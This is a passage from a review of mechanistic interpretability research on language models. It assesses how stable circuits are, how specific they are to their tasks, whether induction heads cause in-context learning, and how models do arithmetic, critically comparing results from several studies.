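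Circuits would also appear interchangeable if the tests were too weak to detect a difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and recall on the MLP blocks in those layers. The researchers then applied the same search and tests to these six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks where the separation is this clean.

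The transfer test might still miss a subtler difference, because it could reliably detect only advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or more, depending on the model. All five models showed a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for a band's own connections. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set ablated activity to zero, but that also reduced the larger models' circuits almost to chance, leaving little room for an advantage to show. When the researchers instead set ablated activity to an average, the circuits kept more of their accuracy, and the advantage was not statistically significant.

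Their circuits also don't specify word positions. If rare and common words use the same connection at different positions, transferring the circuit preserves that connection at both, which could hide a real difference. Positions mattered a lot when researchers tested the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat both names. The tests also don't examine features inside a component, even though Franco and colleagues found that one head can carry different signals for different prompts.

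The result extends to a second task, subject–verb agreement. In the same five models, connections specific to one band gave other bands 94–99% of the benefit. In one model, Pythia-410m, circuits had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on their own band. Both results come from a single family of models, and the circuits on the copying task differed only in the frequency of the words. Rai and colleagues changed more, including the number of people and the position of the answer, so the larger differences they found don't contradict these results.

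### How strong is the evidence from a failed transfer?

Low overlap alone is not evidence of different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37 and still did the same job. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs whose circuits transferred in both. Even circuits found from two halves of one variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58. These figures come from different models and search methods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an overlap around 0.45 is compatible with one mechanism or two.

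When a circuit transfers between two variants in only one direction, that is weak evidence that the variants use different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, while the circuits for more common words got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right, but the other tests found no sign of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of connections, so size can't explain their results. But a harder variant may need more of the same mechanism than an easier variant's circuit includes. This could explain most of the 86 one-way pairs.

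Failure in both directions is better evidence, since each circuit then lacks something that the other variant needs. The evidence is stronger still if the failure is well beyond the noise and recurs when researchers repeat the search on new prompts. Repeating the search several times per variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for each band, would show in how many of the seven pairs the failure recurs. Even where it does, the model might still be using one algorithm, looking up the first and the last box by the same procedure but with different heads.

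If a circuit found using only prompts with rare words also works on prompts with common words, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both. Good scores on both are little evidence of a shared mechanism if the search used both kinds of prompt, because the circuit may contain two separate mechanisms.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

The instability of the search itself has at least a partial solution. *Certified Circuits* describes a procedure that can be added to any search method. It deletes a random part of the example set, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The certified circuit includes only the parts of the network that the search selects nearly every time. The procedure excludes parts that the search nearly always rejects. It makes no decision about the rest, but the circuit omits them too.

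A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that a part certified as in or out would keep that status if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. The limit is one with the default settings for image classifiers. Larger example sets allow more, up to 59 in the paper's experiments.

The guarantee covers only which parts belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit is faithful to the model or will work on new kinds of input. The paper tests performance separately, with good results. In GPT-2 small, certified IOI circuits reached the same accuracy as ordinary ones with 58% fewer connections. In an image classifier, a certified circuit for digital watches dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists.

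On one set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, but each circuit was tested only on pictures of the class it came from. A circuit for crocodiles could therefore score 94% by answering "crocodile" to almost anything. A circuit so much more accurate than the model is also a poor description of what the model does with those pictures.

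Stability also does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. If half the prompts were addition and half were entity binding, randomly deleting prompts would leave the proportions roughly unchanged. The search would probably keep selecting connections from both tasks, and the procedure would certify them as a single circuit.

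## Six tasks compared: are circuits specific to their task?

If a language model used a separate mechanism for every task, a complete set of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Encouragingly, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that GPT-2 Medium uses mostly the same attention heads for two tasks that look quite different. But later work has found so much sharing, even between unrelated tasks, that a circuit may reveal little about the particular task it is supposed to explain.

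### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues compared indirect object identification (IOI) with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them. The researchers used path patching and kept the top 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both.

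The IOI and coloured-objects circuits both detect a repeated word and use the repetition to determine what to copy. In IOI, S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the coloured-objects task, three other heads, called content gatherers, pass on which object the question is about, and largely the same mover heads copy its colour. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about chance for three colours.

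Even without this interference, GPT-2 Medium answers only 49.6% of the questions correctly, though it always names one of the three colours. The inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all three colours. The researchers therefore forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

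That rise is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and redirecting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads' effect on later parts of the model is better evidence. After the change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. So the connection between these two groups of heads seems to work the same way in both tasks.

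Merullo and colleagues examined two more tasks to check whether any two circuits would overlap this much. Only 17% of the parts in a circuit for choosing a later year were also in the IOI circuit, and 22% were in the coloured-objects circuit. For a circuit for naming capital cities, both figures were 25%. But these percentages understate the overlap in attention heads, because at least half the parts in each new circuit are MLP blocks, which the search for the original two circuits left out. The later-year circuit shares three of its nine heads with IOI and four with coloured objects, and the capitals circuit shares four of its seven heads with both. Some of the 0.78 overlap may therefore come from heads that GPT-2 uses for many tasks.

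The overlap between IOI and coloured objects also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, some of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, so the tasks may share this function even though their most important heads differ.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, also found sharing between related tasks. They identified heads in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B that help continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Ablating the heads for any one of these types of sequence made Llama fail 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% for random heads. Lan and colleagues infer that the tasks share circuits. But they tested the ablations only on prompts about numbers and sequences, so Llama might need the same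 heads for almost any task.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied ten string-editing tasks in a small model trained on them. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by only 0.20–0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting it overlapped more, by 0.36–0.42, yet transferred less well than others. Merging two circuits could also produce a new ability. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could copy a string and double its last symbol, but the merged circuit did so 78% of the time.

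### How to measure consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that work on parts shared between circuits doesn't establish whether those parts reflect a shared algorithm or are just necessary for every task. They compared six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, easy science exam questions and hard science exam questions.

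Besides specificity, they measured what they call consistency, or whether the same parts recur across prompts. For each task, they scored every part of the model separately on each of 1,000 prompts. The highest-scoring 10% of parts on a prompt formed its per-example circuit. The task's consensus circuit contained every part that appeared in at least half of the per-example circuits.

Reuse is the average share of a per-example circuit that the consensus circuit covers. If 21 of the 24 components in one prompt's circuit are also in the consensus circuit, reuse for that prompt is 88%. To measure specificity, the researchers ablated the consensus circuit by setting its activity to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average fall from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses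 60 percentage points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 35 when another task's circuit is ablated, its gap is 25 points.

Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with components and once with the individual neurons inside MLP blocks. They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the slope over five points. RelP changes how the slope is calculated so that the scores balance from one layer to the next. *RelP* (2025) reports that the method matches activation patching better than the simplest attribution method does, particularly for MLP blocks, but that comparison did not include EAP-IG.

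| Parts | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their task. The 5.4-point gap comes from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. It is close to zero in the other three models. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced activity with averages instead of zeros.

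The smaller size of neuron circuits relative to the model doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, addition was the only task whose circuit was specific in most models. Even when they kept the top 30% of neurons, the average gap was 15–18 points.

Flaws in the attribution methods don't necessarily explain the low reuse of neurons either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a part's effect can vary widely between inputs even when researchers measure it exactly.

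### A control that runs out of MLP blocks

Removing many parts of a model will hurt its performance whichever parts they are, so Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of parts from outside each circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They report how much more accuracy the model lost from ablating the circuit than from ablating the random sets, as a share of its original accuracy. For component circuits, the average was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. For neuron circuits, it was about 0.5 with both.

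The 0.56 is probably too high, because some circuits leave too few MLP blocks for a matching control. The EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, leaving none for the control, and about 24 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the control must therefore have removed fewer MLP blocks than ablating the circuit, which could account for much of the difference.

The small number of MLP blocks also affects overlap. Under EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. But in Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% amounts to 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 0.85. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical.

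Llama and Qwen provide a better test because most of their circuits contain more heads than MLP blocks. Their EAP-IG specificity gaps are still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. But these circuits also contain a large share of the models' MLP blocks, so ablating any one of them may make the model fail every task. The specificity gap would then be near zero even if the heads in each circuit were specific to its task.

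Another experiment reduces this problem by ablating shared and unshared components separately. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani took the components that appeared in every per-example circuit for a task and divided them into those common to both tasks and those found in only one. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally damaged other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other tasks, the researchers suggest that the exclusive components are either noise from the attribution method or useful to the task but insufficient on their own.

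The choice of attribution method affects circuit overlap more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the *same* task overlap by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56. The overlap between two circuits is therefore not very informative unless the same method produced both. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that overlap also changes with the cut-off for including a part and the level at which researchers compare circuits.

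### When the recurring parts are not the important ones

The neuron circuit for IOI is an exception, since ablating it leaves accuracy on IOI unchanged. This may be partly because neuron circuits contain no attention heads. Li and Subramani found another reason in Gemma 2 2B by using a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into features.

The model's accuracy remained perfect after the researchers ablated the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI prompts. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. A consensus circuit, which includes only features that recur across prompts, can therefore omit the ones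 that determine the answer.

Ablation has little effect on Boolean logic because the Gemma models have little accuracy above guessing to lose. The task has only two possible answers, and the models choose the right one just 57–64% of the time.

Across all six tasks, feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Reuse was higher, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, mostly because of addition. Feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units, but they did not combine the consistency of component circuits with the specificity of neuron circuits.

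A model can consistently reuse the same components without being good at the task. In OLMo-2-1B, a model with published training snapshots, component reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still near chance on four of the six tasks. Sun's *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* reports that consistency across inputs can predict aspects of how well a model generalises. If so, the prediction must depend on more than how often the same components recur, at least early in training.

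### Why different tasks share components

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks are shared infrastructure, which may store knowledge or put words into a form that later layers can use, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. One of the heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker that begins the text, which usually means that a head is doing little. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in a sum or the names in an IOI sentence. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do, so the infrastructure explanation is mostly conjecture.

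Two tasks can also use the same component for different purposes, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so each part represents several. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give an example in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using prompts that state three numbered facts and ask about one of them. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they altered the early activity on prompts about fact 1 so that the models answered about fact 2 instead. The answer switched on every prompt where it should have, and two attention heads the researchers had been tracking became most responsive to fact 2. A list of components would be the same before and after the switch, even though the heads were now processing different information.

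Restoring either of these two heads to its earlier activity undid less than 2% of the switch, so neither controls the answer on its own. The experiment therefore shows that a head's role can change with the task, but not that such changes explain most of the overlap between circuits.

Li and Subramani also consider the possibility that language models normally reuse components across tasks. A model with a general way of finding and copying information can apply it to tasks the model has never seen. On this view, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake, and it was a mistake to expect each task to have its own circuit. Merullo and colleagues' coloured-objects experiment fits this view well.

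### Changing one behaviour through its circuit

Ablating a component circuit to remove one behaviour is likely to damage other abilities about as much. Neuron and feature circuits offer more control, but ablating them still causes side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own circuit removed 55–72% of the accuracy on colour questions and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31% of the accuracy on those two tasks and on addition. Measuring only the intended behaviour would miss this damage, so researchers also need to test any such intervention on unrelated tasks.

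These numbers come from models of at most four billion parameters on tasks with short answers, and larger models may separate tasks better. The numbers also apply less directly to interventions that adjust a direction in a model's activity without turning off any components. Editing the weights that seem to store a fact raises a similar problem, discussed in the section on factual recall.

Merullo and colleagues used a shared circuit without removing any of it, by changing only where four heads attend. A practical version of this intervention would need a way to steer those heads without already knowing the answer.

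## Induction heads: recurrence across models and the claim about in-context learning

Some attention heads may appear in the circuits for many tasks because they do something that helps with almost any text. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) claimed that these heads form in transformers of nearly every size and that they cause most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of its prompt. They called their evidence for the second claim preliminary and indirect. Later work largely supports the first claim, but the second holds at best for one way of measuring in-context learning.

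### How two heads copy a sequence

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. An induction circuit uses two heads in different layers to predict B. When the model processes B, a previous-token head copies information about A into B's residual stream, which labels B's position as "came after A". When the model reaches the second A, the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the labels at all earlier positions. The label at B matches, so the head attends to B and raises B's logit.

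The induction head uses the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this circuit. The rule works for any tokens A and B, even if the pair never occurred in training. Researchers therefore detect induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of the same string. A head qualifies if, at each token in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed it in the first copy and raises that token's logit.

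This definition describes what a head does, and models can produce that behaviour in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the *position* of the first A to the second A, and the induction head uses it to attend to the token right after the first A.

### What Olsson and colleagues tested

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the larger models. In the same window, the gap between the two tokens grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. (At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about one and a half times the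 probability.)

The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone can't show that the heads cause the improvement, although *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) notes that people widely cite it as evidence that they do. Olsson and colleagues also ran two kinds of causal experiment. In one, they changed the architecture so that a single head could see each token together with the one before it, which removes the need for a second layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise hardly do, and two-layer models developed it earlier. In the other, they ablated heads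 one at a time in models of up to six layers. In the small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

They graded their own evidence for each type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models (up to 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
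| Induction heads cause most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the large models and only about 15 snapshots of each, so their case for those models rests mostly on the curves looking alike from the smallest model to the largest. The simplest explanation for this similarity is that the mechanism is the same. They also gave the best objection, which is that the early window may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. A large model has enough heads to form many useful combinations at once, and induction might be a minor one.

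### Do the heads recur across seeds?

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results show that induction heads recur across model sizes but not how much the random seed matters. Circuit research rarely tests the effect of the seed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit studies cover one model, and often a single snapshot of it.

Trott tested half of the circuit, the previous-token heads, in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. He gave each network ten English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much each head attended to the token just before the current one. In all 36 networks, the strongest such head emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on training step explained 95% of the variance in that head's attention across all seeds and sizes. In larger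 models, the head emerged slightly earlier and its attention peaked higher.

The heads' location varied much more. In Pythia-14M, which has only six layers, they usually formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little consistency across model sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the model depends on them, and he notes that this isn't enough to establish their function. His networks also all belonged to one family and had the same training data. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that induction heads also appear at about step 1,000 in seven Pythia models, so the two halves of the circuit seem to form at about the same time.

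Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, provides causal evidence across seeds, although for a different retrieval task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories six times, each from a different seed. Some texts stated a secret code word and asked for it later. All six networks learned to answer, but the heads that Xu's method picked out differed from seed to seed. In one network, they were four heads in the first layer. Ablating them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other first-layer heads made no difference. In the other five networks, the heads were in the last three of the eight layers.

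These circuits may use different mechanisms. The four heads in the first network are in its first layer, so they can't use the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer and can't be the second half of a standard induction circuit. They probably detect the code word directly, since it always came from the same list of 512 words.

Xu also concludes that a second network uses the same four first-layer heads as the first, because ablating them in the second network cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so such a match would be a strange coincidence. The control removed heads only from the last two layers, so ablating any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy as much.

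For induction itself, Xu ablated both halves of the circuit in three larger models from different developers or with different designs. The prompts contained one pair of random tokens, A B, and ended with a second A. The figures show how often the model's top prediction was B:

| Model | Intact | Without 3–4 induction heads | Without 8–9 previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
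| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In all three models, ablating either half nearly eliminates the copying, as the two-head account predicts. But the intact models rarely managed the task, so they had little accuracy to lose. The random control was also unreliable for Pythia 1B. When Xu repeated it nine times with a larger set of heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, so removing random heads sometimes made the model much better at copying. The result is more convincing for a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. Removing six selected heads reduced its accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads reduced it to 10.6%. Xu had only one seed of each of these models.

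Two smaller studies suggest how networks that behave alike can differ internally. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M and found that their residual streams differed by what looks like a random rotation. Two networks could therefore do the same thing but represent it along unrelated directions. This result concerns only directions, so it doesn't show whether the networks have the same kinds of head. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) trained tiny two-layer models to make a verb agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four seeds, so the fourth apparently had another way to get the answer. These models had only one head per layer, so they are weak evidence about language models.

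### Do they cause in-context learning?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues did, to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "cat, cats; dog, dogs; house", a model should continue with "houses". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "houses" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Several studies nevertheless linked induction heads to this ability. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the 1% and 3% of heads with the strongest induction pattern and compared the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers. Yin and Steinhardt cite it among the studies that found a significant drop in accuracy, but they argue that such studies had attributed to induction heads the effects of another kind of head.

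*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had identified these other heads, now known as function-vector heads. They carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the plural". To find them, researchers record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task. They then insert this average into prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, and check whether the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. If it does, the head's output must contain information about the task that the shuffled examples do not provide. Some, but not all, of the heads found this way in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, also showed the induction pattern on random tokens.

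Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to seven billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five only 5–15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Ablating the strongest induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too.

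To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks using ten-example prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Conclusions drawn from that model alone would have been wrong for the larger ones, and Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong universality.

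The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on tasks of this kind, but selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. The comparison isn't circular, because they used different tasks to select the heads and to test them, but one would still expect heads chosen for their effect on accuracy to affect it more. Even allowing for this bias, the results count against the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, because removing them would then have reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

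The result was different on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected that gap more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 claim therefore has more support on this measure than on the one many readers had in mind. In the smallest models, however, ablating either kind of head had little more effect on the gap than ablating random heads. This is in tension with Olsson and colleagues' causal evidence, which came from small models, although they trained different ones and didn't exclude heads that had both functions from ablation.

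Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, long after induction heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism, but they haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer a task from examples and found that a different circuit emerged in each of several phases, whereas models that only have to copy go through a single abrupt change.

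### Copying words instead of tokens

Olsson and colleagues had anticipated that literal copying would not be enough. They proposed that induction heads in large models also do a looser kind of matching, in which the earlier pair only has to be similar to A and B. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model met the random-token test and also attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German.

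In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about seven or eight billion parameters and found that mostly separate heads attend to the next token and to the end of the next word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", ordinary induction heads attend to "window", the next token. Other heads, which they call concept induction heads, attend to "ane", the word's last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. The strongest heads of the two kinds overlapped little, although a few, such as head 2 in layer 11 of Llama-2-7B, attended to both tokens.

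Ablating the concept heads in Llama-2-7B made it less accurate at translating a list of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the token heads made it worse at copying nonsense, but it could still do the other tasks. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either group of heads is enough. With 32 token heads ablated, it began to paraphrase sentences that it should have repeated exactly, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

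Whether this counts for or against the 2022 proposal depends on the definition of an induction head. Copying from context seems to matter for tasks that involve meaning, but the heads that pass the random-token test are mostly not the ones that do that copying. The test is therefore a poor way to find the heads responsible for in-context learning in a large model.

### A newer effect explained by the old circuit

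In at least one case, induction turned out to explain much of a behaviour that researchers had attributed to a more elaborate mechanism. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave a language model a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model learned to continue with valid neighbours, and its internal representations of the words came to form a grid too. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations and uses them to choose the next step.

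Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model only needs to recall which words have followed the current one, since any such word must be a neighbour. Before ablation, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Ablating four induction heads reduced this to 0.60, and ablating 32 reduced it to 0.40. Ablating 32 previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30, while ablating random heads left it at about 0.85.

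The grid may be a side effect of previous-token heads, which mix some of each word's predecessor into its representation. In this task, the predecessor is always a neighbour. Arditi assigned the 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this one step, the vectors formed a clear grid along their two directions of greatest variation. In the real model, ablating previous-token heads destroyed the grid, while ablating 32 induction heads left it intact but more than halved performance. So the grid can't be sufficient for the task, though one might have supposed it was from Park and colleagues' account.

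Some of the behaviour remains unexplained. Without its 32 strongest induction heads, the model still does better than the score of about 0.20 it would get by spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words. Arditi also points out that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, yet the grid becomes clear only after many words.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) argues that simple copying can't explain a model's predictions when a prompt mixes walks on a grid with walks on a ring. The more evidence there is for the ring, the longer the prompt has to be before the model predicts grid steps, which the paper attributes to competition between beliefs about the two layouts. But a circuit that only recalls pairs could also need a longer prompt, because when more of the prompt follows the ring, there are fewer grid steps to copy.

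Copying pairs is enough for a single grid, but it would fail if the right successor depended on the wider context. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examined such sequences and found that induction heads rely on other heads that identify the current context. Ablating these context-identifying heads made the induction heads attend to the right place less often and worsened the models' predictions. Ablating random heads did much less harm.

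### Why this circuit recurs

Trott suggests that induction heads recur because what they do is so close to what language models are trained to do. Names and phrases often repeat within a text, so what followed a token earlier helps predict what will follow it now. This helps enough that Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the overall training loss when the heads formed, whereas learning arithmetic would barely show there. The circuit is also simple, and the same two heads work for every pair of tokens.

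Few other circuits in this literature have all these advantages. Indirect object identification matters only in certain sentences, and a network that learns modular addition gains little from using one set of frequencies over another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines a task that is common in ordinary text but harder to do in a general way. It looks for heads that help a model distinguish "marinated lamb" from "friendly lamb" by attending from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. Ablating such heads impaired the distinction, especially in Pythia-14M. But in that model the heads often stopped attending to the right word when it was moved further from the noun or changed to a verb. Pythia-410M had several heads that were robust to these changes. A small model may thus have a head that seems to recognise meaning but mostly depends on word order.

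Next-token prediction rewards copying regardless of which heads do it, so we have no reason to expect every model to have the same number of copying heads or to have them in the same place. In Xu's tests, two heads did nearly all the copying in OLMo 1B, compared with about six in Pythia 1B. In the copying task with rare and common words, searches within a single model also kept finding different connections that did the same job.

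## Arithmetic in language models: from toy algorithms to many heuristics

Few texts contain sums, so learning to add improves a language model's predictions much less than learning to copy. Language models still learn to add, using weights that they also need for everything else. Their task differs slightly from that of the small networks that add mod 59 or mod 113, because ordinary sums don't wrap around. Researchers have given three accounts of how language models add: a large collection of narrow rules, a version of the Clock algorithm, and parallel paths that each compute part of the answer. The sum 36 + 59 shows how much these accounts differ.

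### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, with numbers up to 300. They looked for circuits only on prompts the model answered correctly. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads (six for addition) copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer there. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. This figure is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, so a circuit can score well even if it ranks a wrong answer slightly above the right one.

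About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded when a number or the result was even, had a certain last digit or left a certain remainder when divided. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most.

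On this account, no neuron computes 36 + 59. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of answers from 80 to 110 and another those of answers ending in 5. Only 85, 95 and 105 benefit from both. If another neuron favours answers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, then 95 comes out on top. (These three rules are invented, but they are of the types that Nikankin and colleagues found.)

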